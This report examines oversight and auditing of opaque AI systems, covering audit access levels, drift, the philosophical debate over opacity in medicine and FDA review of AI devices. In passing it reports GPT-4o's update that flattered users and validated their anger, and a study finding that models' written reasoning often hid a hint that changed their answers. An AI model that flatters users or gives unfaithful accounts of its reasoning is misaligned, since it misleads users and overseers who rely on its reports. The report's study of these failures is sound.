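# Oversight and Auditing of Opaque AI Systems Without Alarmism

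## What opacity, oversight and auditing mean

Hospitals, banks, employers and welfare offices use machine learning systems to help decide whom to treat first, whom to lend to, whom to interview and whose claim to investigate. The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer has tuned until the function fits past examples. Nobody writes down the rule that turns a person's file into a score. A specialist can work out the rule from the parameters of a small model, but even the makers of a large model, with billions of parameters, usually cannot.

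A system is opaque when the people who need to judge it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The same system may therefore be clear to the engineer who built it and opaque to a patient, judge or regulator. Oversight is what outsiders and the system's makers do to keep it in check, such as demanding documents, running tests, monitoring results and ordering changes. An audit is a narrower activity, a structured check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that conclusion gives the people who rely on it.

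### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical knowledge among the people who face the system, and the complexity of machine-learning models. She separated them because different forms of opacity require different remedies, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes in extending her scheme to the institutions that govern AI.

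Secrecy was the obstacle to overseeing nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, recounts that managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predictions, and that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to the lawsuit that followed, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure does not mean that nine in ten of all denials were wrong. Outsiders could have seen without any mathematics that these numbers called for a closer look, but only the company had them. The remedy was a March 2026 order from a federal court in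 Minnesota requiring UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials, staff performance records and the workings of its internal AI review board.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate how likely a patient is to enter hospital or die within 90 days. The model behind it is a logistic regression, one of the simplest in statistics: each fact about the patient carries a fixed weight, and a formula turns the weighted sum into a probability. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) list the weights in a supplement to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. A statistician could work out any patient's score from that list, but most patients would need someone to interpret it for them, so a court order to disclose the weights would do little for a veteran puzzled by the score. For this kind of problem, *The Tyranny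 of Data?* (2016) recommends independent experts who advise the people affected, along with wider education in computational thinking.

Complexity can make a system opaque even to experts with full access to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and found within days that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company had every parameter, the training data and the staff who had made the changes. Even so, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave only an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. One remedy is to use a simpler model, though *The Tyranny of Data?* warns that this may reduce accuracy. Another is to accept the complexity and study the system's behaviour. Cofone points out that engineers who cannot explain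 a particular output can still describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs. Complexity therefore does not excuse a vendor from answering a question about error rates.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

A transparency requirement is a duty to disclose specified facts about a system to the public, a regulator or the people affected. For example, a law might require a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants to publish its refusal rate for each age group. The bank can comply without anyone understanding the model. The level of detail required can also vary by audience. Cofone suggests aggregate results for the public, detailed validation studies for regulators, and code only for auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

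An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output, such as a bank's scorecard that adds twenty points for a steady job and subtracts ten for a missed payment. The model is still interpretable if the bank keeps the scorecard secret, even though the public then knows nothing about it.

An explanation method leaves the opaque model in place and produces an account of its output afterwards. A common kind changes one input at a time, records how the score moves and lists the inputs that moved it most. That account may not reflect how the model works. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with either a certain postcode or a certain employer, and an applicant has both. Changing only one of them doesn't change the refusal. The method therefore gives neither any weight, even though together they fully explain the decision. Casper, Ezell and colleagues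 (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

### Who audits, and what they may see

The American National Standards Institute's guide *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained* describes the three conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says these internal reviews improve code, training data and risk assessments before a product is released, but that outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent. In a second-party audit, a customer or its contractor examines a supplier, as when a public agency checks face recognition software for bias before buying it. A third-party audit, in the strict sense, is done by a body that neither built nor uses the system and has no stake in the result.

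In practice, people use these terms more loosely. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe that some people would call a consultant hired by the company a third party, although the payment may disqualify the consultant as "external" oversight. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts auditors as third parties only if the company did not hire them, a group that includes regulators, journalists and non-profits. Because the label is ambiguous, readers of an audit report learn more by asking who chose the auditor, who paid and who controlled publication. Independence also doesn't guarantee a good audit. Raji and colleagues note that before 2019, the US government's regular tests of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups, so for years they missed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely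 identified.

Auditors also differ in how much of a system they may see. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. An auditor of hiring software could, for example, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internal parameters and computations, which allows a far more efficient search for inputs that make the model fail. Auditors who may also retrain the model slightly can find out whether it has dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues place "grey-box" arrangements between the two, such as letting auditors see the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs.

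They use a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data, documentation, the findings of internal tests and technical help from the developer. An auditor who has every parameter but no training data cannot trace a fault back to that data. An auditor who has only documents must take the company's tests on trust. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the categories differently, counting training data as part of white-box access and using "grey-box" for the logs and instructions available to a business that deploys someone else's model.

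According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams usually have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers and users have black-box access. Except for regulators, more independent groups tend to have less access. Limited access matters because no one can test every input, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Experiments are needed to measure how much more auditors find with deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes graded levels of assurance for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), argues that meaningful assurance requires non-public information about both the technology and the organisation.

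Formal access can also be too limited in practice. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that auditors need data and computing power as well as access, and describes an inquiry into a security breach involving OpenAI's technology. The investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

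### Why a check expires

Before putting a system into use, careful organisations validate it by testing whether the model performs as claimed on data and in settings other than those it was built on. The result describes the system and its surroundings at the time of testing. Drift is a later change in performance caused by changes in the data, the users or the system itself.

The veterans' risk score drifted even though nobody had changed its formula and a statistician can follow every step of it. Kolla and colleagues applied the original weights to records from successive years. Among patients the score placed in the top tenth for risk, 18.3% entered hospital or died within 90 days in 2016, compared with 14.3% in 2020. The researchers estimate that this change added 18,288 false alarms. Most of the fall occurred because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, while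 the score still flagged a tenth of them. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, so the drift came with the pandemic, and anyone testing the score in 2018 would have had no warning.

When a company rents a model from a provider, the provider can change it overnight. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. Any outside audit from the month before would have described a model that users no longer had.

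Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured the problem over a year by asking language models to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used to access it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Every model in every round showed that preference, so the first audit's finding on the direction of the bias still held, although its estimate of the size was out of date. In their documents, the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes.

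The usual answer is ongoing monitoring, which means checking a system repeatedly after it enters use, including through reports of incidents and changes. This is difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards agency NIST, report that the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. For example, a bank does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Participants in the agency's workshops also complained that third-party evaluations are "often one-off events".

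### Overreaction and underreaction

Overseers overreact when they restrict or burden a system more than the evidence about its risks and benefits supports. They underreact when they leave a harmful system unchecked although reasonable scrutiny would have exposed the harm. The two errors harm different people. If a regulator keeps a sound diagnostic tool out of hospitals, doctors will find some patients' illnesses late, and those patients will probably never know that a tool could have helped. If a faulty tool stays in use, it harms the people it misjudges, who may know that something went wrong but lack the means to prove it.

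In this report, alarmism means treating opacity by itself as sufficient evidence of danger. Philosophers dispute whether opacity is any reason for alarm at all. The opposite mistake is to call an opaque system harmless because nobody has found harm, which is weak evidence if nobody has looked.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator audits 100 opaque AI systems, of which 5 are harmful. The audit catches 80% of the harmful systems and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 4 harmful systems and 9.5 harmless ones, and misses 1 harmful system. Only about 30% of its flags are right, even though the audit is fairly accurate, because harmless systems greatly outnumber harmful ones. If 20 of the 100 systems were harmful, about two thirds of the same audit's flags would be right.

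The regulator can also move the threshold, asking for less evidence before flagging a system (a stricter audit) or for more (a looser one). With invented but plausible error rates, the choices look like this:

| Rule | Harmful systems flagged | Harmless systems flagged | Share of flags that are right | Harmful systems that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every opaque system | 5 | 95 | 5% | 0 |
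| Stricter: catches 95%, wrongly flags 25% | 4.75 | 23.75 | 17% | 0.25 |
| Original: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Looser: catches 60%, wrongly flags 3% | 3 | 2.85 | 51% | 2 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 5 |

The top row represents an alarmist policy and the bottom row a complacent one. Moving from the looser audit to the original wrongly flags between six and seven more harmless systems for each additional harmful one caught. Moving from the original to the stricter audit wrongly flags 19 more for each additional harmful one caught, which is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than 19 times as bad as a wrong flag. Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, but better evidence can. For example, an audit that caught 90% of harmful systems and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would beat the original on both counts.

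The harm a wrong flag does depends on what follows it. Only about one in seven of the veterans whom the risk score flagged in 2020 entered hospital or died within 90 days, a lower hit rate than the invented audit's. But the health service uses the score to direct extra care, so a false alarm mostly wastes effort. If the regulator banned every flagged system, it would ban nine or ten harmless ones along with four harmful ones. If it instead gave flagged systems a second audit, equally accurate and with independent errors, about 3.2 harmful systems and fewer than one harmless system would remain under suspicion after both audits. However, an average of 1.8 harmful systems would get through instead of 1.

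## Whether opacity is itself a reason for alarm

A regulator who flagged every opaque system would have to believe either that opaque systems fail more often than others, or that using them wrongs people even when the results are good. Philosophers have argued about both beliefs since 2019, usually using medicine as the test case. The conclusion of most of the best-known arguments is that opacity matters less than its critics think. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees, and argues that high-stakes decisions can and should be made without opaque models.

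### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque models with drugs. As *Putting explainable AI in context* recounts, he held that accuracy makes the need for explanations less pressing. His argument runs:

1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that trials have shown to work, even if nobody knows why it works.
2. An opaque model that has passed comparable tests is in the same position as that treatment.
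3. So doctors may rightly use the model, for the task it was tested on, without an explanation of its outputs.

The history of medicine supports the premise about treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and the reason lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Confident explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, which trials eventually disproved. London called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". He also argued that hospitals should use a model only for tasks on which it has been validated, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and recheck it as practice changes.

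The comparison between models and drugs is harder to defend. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many models change. Even a fixed model can drift. They imagine one that correctly treats a postcode near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. The factory closes and the risk falls, but the model keeps overdiagnosing the people who live there. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have hurt anyone, and each operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose the mistake. An explanation might help too, but it wouldn't be enough. The veterans' risk score drifted even though its weights were readable.

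A system's tests can also fail to match its intended use from the start. Researchers once trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. The records were accurate, but hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients that care. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received the extra care. The researchers noticed it because one of their models consisted of readable rules.

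London answers that the prediction was correct for patients receiving standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had validated it for. He is right, but someone still has to notice that the task the model was tested on differs from the real one, and a readable rule makes that much easier. Performance also varies between places even when the task stays the same. A widely used American sepsis model did far worse at an outside hospital than its developer had reported.

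Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the "lethal prejudice" charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* by pointing out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. Suppose doctors alone are right in 85 cases out of 100, an opaque model in 95 and an interpretable one in 92. Doctors who follow the opaque model in a random half of cases would be right in 90, fewer than the 92 they would get right by always following the interpretable one. London's proposed trials could show whether doctors behave this way, provided they measure what happens to patients and not only the model's score.

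### A double standard for machines

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, compare the machine with the person it would replace. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their reasoning in order to attack it. In simpler words:

1. An opaque AI system can tell us at least as much about its decisions as a human decision-maker can.
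2. If so, there is no good reason to demand more from the system than we accept from people.
3. So the demand that opaque AI become more transparent is a mistake.

There is good evidence that people are opaque. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's income as the reason for a decision that was actually based on a scruffy jacket. Judges write reasons, but psychological research finds that prejudicial publicity sways them about as much as it sways jurors. Zerilli and colleagues therefore objected when a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that regulators be able to insist on more transparent AI in law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Human professionals in those fields could not meet such a standard. The group does support a right to explanation, but wants the explanations to resemble ordinary human reasons, as when an insurer tells a driver that fewer trips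 at night would have earned a cheaper rate.

The Psychologist reports that one team of psychologists concluded that people only think they understand human decision-makers, and that stricter transparency rules for more accurate algorithms could harm society. The magazine adds that someone has to show that the algorithm is more accurate.

Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that AI systems need only be as transparent as people. Hill argues that human thought processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe, while those of AI systems change quickly and vary with the data and goals behind them. Hill's extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do. A more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. The history of human prejudice makes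 it hard to call human judgement safe. But institutions have had centuries to learn where people go wrong and to develop safeguards such as appeals and second opinions, and they have no such experience with a newly released model.

Machines also differ from people in scale. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten, and their errors are independent. A creditworthy applicant who tries all ten will almost certainly get a loan. If all ten rent the same model, one creditworthy applicant in ten can't get a loan from any of them. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people also decide for millions, such as the judges of a supreme court, so the standard should depend on the stakes and not on who decides. That seems correct, but it still means holding a widely used model to a higher standard than a single loan officer. Scale is a stronger reason to test a model than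 to require explanations of its decisions, because a statistician can find an error repeated a million times more easily than one officer's prejudices, which may be scattered through a few dozen files.

Engineers can also inspect and redesign software in ways that are impossible with a judge's mind. Günther and Kasirzadeh, cited in *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) on the other side of the debate, think a higher standard is appropriate for machines. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people, shows why a human-style reason may not be enough. Hearing that the flight software "believed" the nose was too high would have helped little. Engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, because they could change that.

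### Deferring to a machine as to an expert

Ross thinks the ordinary decision-maker is the wrong comparison. Most patients cannot follow a specialist's reasoning, yet they are right to rely on it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson can have good reason to believe an expert without having done the inquiry or being able to do it or judge the evidence. That reason comes from institutions. Medical boards license doctors and strike off bad ones, and independent experts usually agree.

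Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions to AI and would allow an opaque system in an important decision only if neither people nor interpretable models have done the task on the same scale, no interpretable model could practically do it, and the system's makers are unable to explain the system in the time available. Being unwilling to pay for that work does not count as being unable. The benefits must also outweigh the harm a failure would cause. Forecasting extreme weather might qualify, but Ross acknowledges that many opaque systems already in use would not. The comparison with experts therefore justifies much less use of opaque systems than London's comparison with drugs does.

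Ross's argument is weakest on certification. Ross concedes that society's experience with opaque AI is too short and too troubled to show which certifiers deserve trust, and suggests building several independent models for the same task to see whether they agree. This works only if the models' errors are independent. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong on 2.8% of yes-or-no questions. If they learned the same mistakes from the same data, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement will provide no more assurance than a single model's answer.

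### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general theory, which they call computational reliabilism:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time.
2. People can establish that a medical AI system is such a process without following its computations.
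3. So a doctor can be justified in believing the output of an opaque system.

A reliable system's next result is more likely to be trustworthy than that of a system whose earlier successes were luck. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and they can check whether a result reflects the real world or a quirk of the model. The other two kinds are the history of similar systems and the judgement of experts in the field.

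They also argue that explanation methods cannot solve this problem. Suppose a second program draws a chart of the features that led the first to diagnose skin cancer. The doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program, and asking for an explanation of that program raises the same problem again. This is a good argument against trusting an explanation merely because it looks clear, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program to explain them.

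A system can be reliable overall and bad for some of the people it judges. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, says the theory tolerates occasional errors and even low predictive accuracy if the system is reliable on the whole. But if a system is right only half the time for a group that makes up 5% of cases, and about 97% of the time for everyone else, it is still right 95% of the time overall. Anyone who claims that a system is reliable therefore has to specify for whom and for which task.

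Véliz and colleagues add that people tend to trust automated advice too much, and that a recommendation can hide a value judgement. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can question them. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answer that their list of evidence is open to additions, such as measures of a system's uncertainty. They think doctors should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and the input data are good, and should watch for their own skills declining, but they do not expect doctors to become programmers.

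Durán and Jongsma never claimed that a justified belief settles what to do. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at risk of a serious infection, two doctors who are both trying to be safe may act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

According to *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Ferrario and colleagues define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while relaxing the monitoring of whatever makes it reliable. But systems drift, so evidence of their reliability depends on continued monitoring, which this kind of trust would reduce.

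### Whether the opaque model is needed at all

Rudin's 2019 argument begins a step earlier, when an organisation chooses its model:

1. If an interpretable model does a high-stakes task as well as an opaque one, the organisation should use the interpretable model, because people can check it.
2. For most high-stakes tasks, skilled researchers can build an interpretable model that does as well.
3. So organisations should build interpretable models for these tasks instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

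The argument depends mostly on the premise about performance. In a passage Ross quotes, Rudin reasoned that if a pattern is strong enough for an opaque model to use, an interpretable model might find it too. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. Rudin accepted that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but wrote that she had not yet found one.

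Rudin's critics doubt that her argument holds everywhere. Ross notes that interpretable models are not guaranteed to perform as well as opaque ones, and Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI at all. Rudin's case is strongest where the inputs already mean something to people, like income or previous convictions, and weaker for scans, where the inputs are millions of pixels. An interpretable model can also be bad. Amsterdam, for example, built one to detect welfare fraud and dropped it after a failed pilot.

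Still, regulators can apply Rudin's argument by asking the developer to build the best interpretable model it can and report the difference in accuracy. If there is no difference, the opacity brings no benefit. If the opaque model finds many more tumours, London's warning applies. A developer that prefers its opaque product has little incentive to build a good interpretable model, so the regulator may want someone else to do it.

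### When explanations mislead

A rule that requires an explanation for every output would keep the accurate model but would not always give people the model's actual reasons. This makes it a weaker compromise between London and Rudin than it can seem. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises work by Boris Babic and colleagues, who describe the explanations as coming from a second, simpler function that approximates the opaque model's outputs. Suppose a bank's simple function agrees with 95 out of every 100 of its model's refusals. Among 100,000 refused applicants, the simple function would have accepted 5,000, so any reasons it produces for them cannot be why the model refused.

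In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found a failure of this kind in saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image most affected a model's output. The researchers replaced the model's trained parameters with random numbers, wiping out what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Faithful maps should have changed drastically. Some did, but certain popular methods produced almost the same maps as before. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, so they would have looked just as convincing for a model that had learned nothing.

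Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that even a faithful heat map can mislead a doctor. The map may highlight part of a chest X-ray without showing what about that part mattered, and doctors will tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. They concluded that current explanation methods could not justify individual decisions to doctors or patients, and recommended thorough validation instead. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults.

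Newer systems can explain themselves in fluent English, which makes an unfaithful account harder to spot. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer. In the cases where the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures don't carry over to current systems, but auditors can still use the method to test an explanation, by changing something known to affect the decision and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

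*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues for keeping explanations because even approximate ones can improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Researchers can easily test the claim about accuracy by comparing clinicians who see explanations with those who don't. The claim about justification is weaker, because a doctor who justifies a decision with an unfaithful explanation gives the patient a false reason.

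People who want to challenge a decision need to know the reasons for it, even when the model is accurate on average. Imagine that a bank refuses a woman a loan because its records wrongly show that she has no income. She needs to know which facts counted against her so that she can correct any errors, and American lenders must already give refused applicants specific reasons. She does not need to know how the model's parameters interact. But if an unfaithful explanation names her postcode instead of her income, she will contest the wrong thing.

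A doctor or official who reviews each output can catch some of an opaque system's errors. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman found a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Governing opacity or preparing for failure

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes a framework called LoBOX, which begins by removing avoidable opacity. In one illustration, a welfare agency sends out automated rejections without reasons. After an audit, the agency gives applicants the specific grounds, the relevant rules and a way to appeal, though the model remains as complicated as before.

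For the opacity that remains, LoBOX has organisations limit how they use the system and apply explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Where explanation fails, institutions provide oversight through outside audits, appeals and staff who can overrule the system. Herrera and Calderón describe a group of banks whose loan model yields widely differing explanations for similar applicants. The banks' regulator makes them publish differences in approval rates between groups, gives applicants an ombudsperson, and requires recertification before the model changes. If audits keep finding problems, the developer has to retrain or simplify the model.

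The main objection to LoBOX is that it depends on institutions that may be missing or incompetent. A patient who can't judge the model must now judge the auditor, which is a new form of Durán and Jongsma's problem. Herrera and Calderón acknowledge that trust in institutions is low in many countries and that their framework is still conceptual. The order of the steps is also questionable. LoBOX introduces a simpler model after oversight has found persistent failures, whereas Rudin would have the developer try one before anybody is harmed.

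In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and speed recovery whatever goes wrong, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose drastic steps like restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, which they think would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a handful of companies. By this reasoning, the first response to an unexplained system in a hospital should be monitoring and a backup plan rather than a ban.

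Resilience works only if people notice the harm in time and can recover from it. In Véliz and colleagues' example, patients who have unnecessary surgery never find out, so they have no incident to report. Slow adoption also gives no protection once a system is in wide use, because a single update reaches everyone at once. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, but a hospital can't undo an operation, and nobody would be left to recover from Hill's worst case, if it is possible at all.

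## How US regulators oversee medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices, including some software, companies may sell in the United States. When it reviews an AI device, it mostly evaluates how well the product performs and seldom asks how the model arrives at its outputs. London's argument from medicine supports that approach, but London also wanted trials, and most AI devices reach hospitals without one. Opacity matters mainly for an exemption covering software whose advice a clinician can check, because it can determine whether the FDA reviews a product at all.

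### Three routes to market

The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on how risky its device is and whether something similar is already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three main routes. Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and test performance to one already legally on the market (the predicate). A company with a new program for marking suspicious spots on chest scans could choose an older program of the same kind as the predicate, run the new one on stored scans and show that it does about as well. It usually doesn't have to test the program in a clinic.

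A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate goes through the De Novo route, where the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later products can claim equivalence to it. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public records of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and only 2 through premarket approval. The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and were unclear for 180. Of the 505 studies, only 12 were randomised trials and 41 were other prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. Another 193 tested the software on past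 cases, and 259 had no stated design. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age, so hospitals often couldn't tell which patients a device was reliable for. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but hospitals have to choose products from the public record.

A chain of 510(k) clearances can also carry forward a gap in testing. If nobody tested the first device on patients, a second device can match it, and a third can match the second, still without patient testing. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) criticise the route for this reason in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Windecker and colleagues add that a predicate may even be a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

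### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA judges a device as it stands at one moment and expects it to stay much the same. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again, which suits a hip implant better than a model that its makers could improve every few months. In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued that August, sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. In practice it works like this:

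1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. It describes how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer can make a listed change, run the agreed tests and release the new version if it passes, without a new application.

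*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that, under this permission, the manufacturer may not let the model keep learning on its own, give it a new medical purpose or replace it at will.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has been through the process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). The developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used for training and check that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups. A company could meet all these conditions without being able to explain how its model reads a scan.

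Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 and found plans for 43 (5.4%). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of those plans publicly listed the permitted changes, but only 74% described how users would hear about them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices. The share depends on which devices one counts, but most have no plan by either count.

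Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* raises this limitation about a similar European proposal. Some manufacturers may also not intend to update their models. A device whose model isn't updated is easier to regulate, but its performance can still drift.

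### When opacity brings software under review

In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, single test results and published guidelines.
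3. It offers recommendations to a health professional, and does not direct the decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Under the last condition, opacity triggers scrutiny. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives two examples. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can be exempt if it identifies the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them and points out missing data. A program that suggests next steps after a mammogram is a device, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and has summary results. Doctors using it can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developer kept the training and test cases separate, or which variables most influenced the suggestion.

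The developer could fix the first two problems by disclosing more. The third is harder to fix because, if the model is complex, the developer may need an explanation method to identify which variables mattered, and those methods can be unfaithful. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the general approach, the data and the validation results, however complex or secret the software is, but it does not ask for the model's parameters.

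A product that loses the exemption can still be sold, but the manufacturer normally has to take one of the routes to market, where the main question is again how well the product performs. Requiring this review for opaque products seems sensible, because if doctors can't check the advice themselves, somebody else should check the product. The exemption is weaker when a program gives poor advice for reasons doctors can read. If the program meets all four conditions, the FDA will not review it before doctors start using it, so catching the poor advice depends on the doctor. The FDA warns that overreliance on automated advice gets worse under time pressure, so it does not exempt software for urgent decisions.

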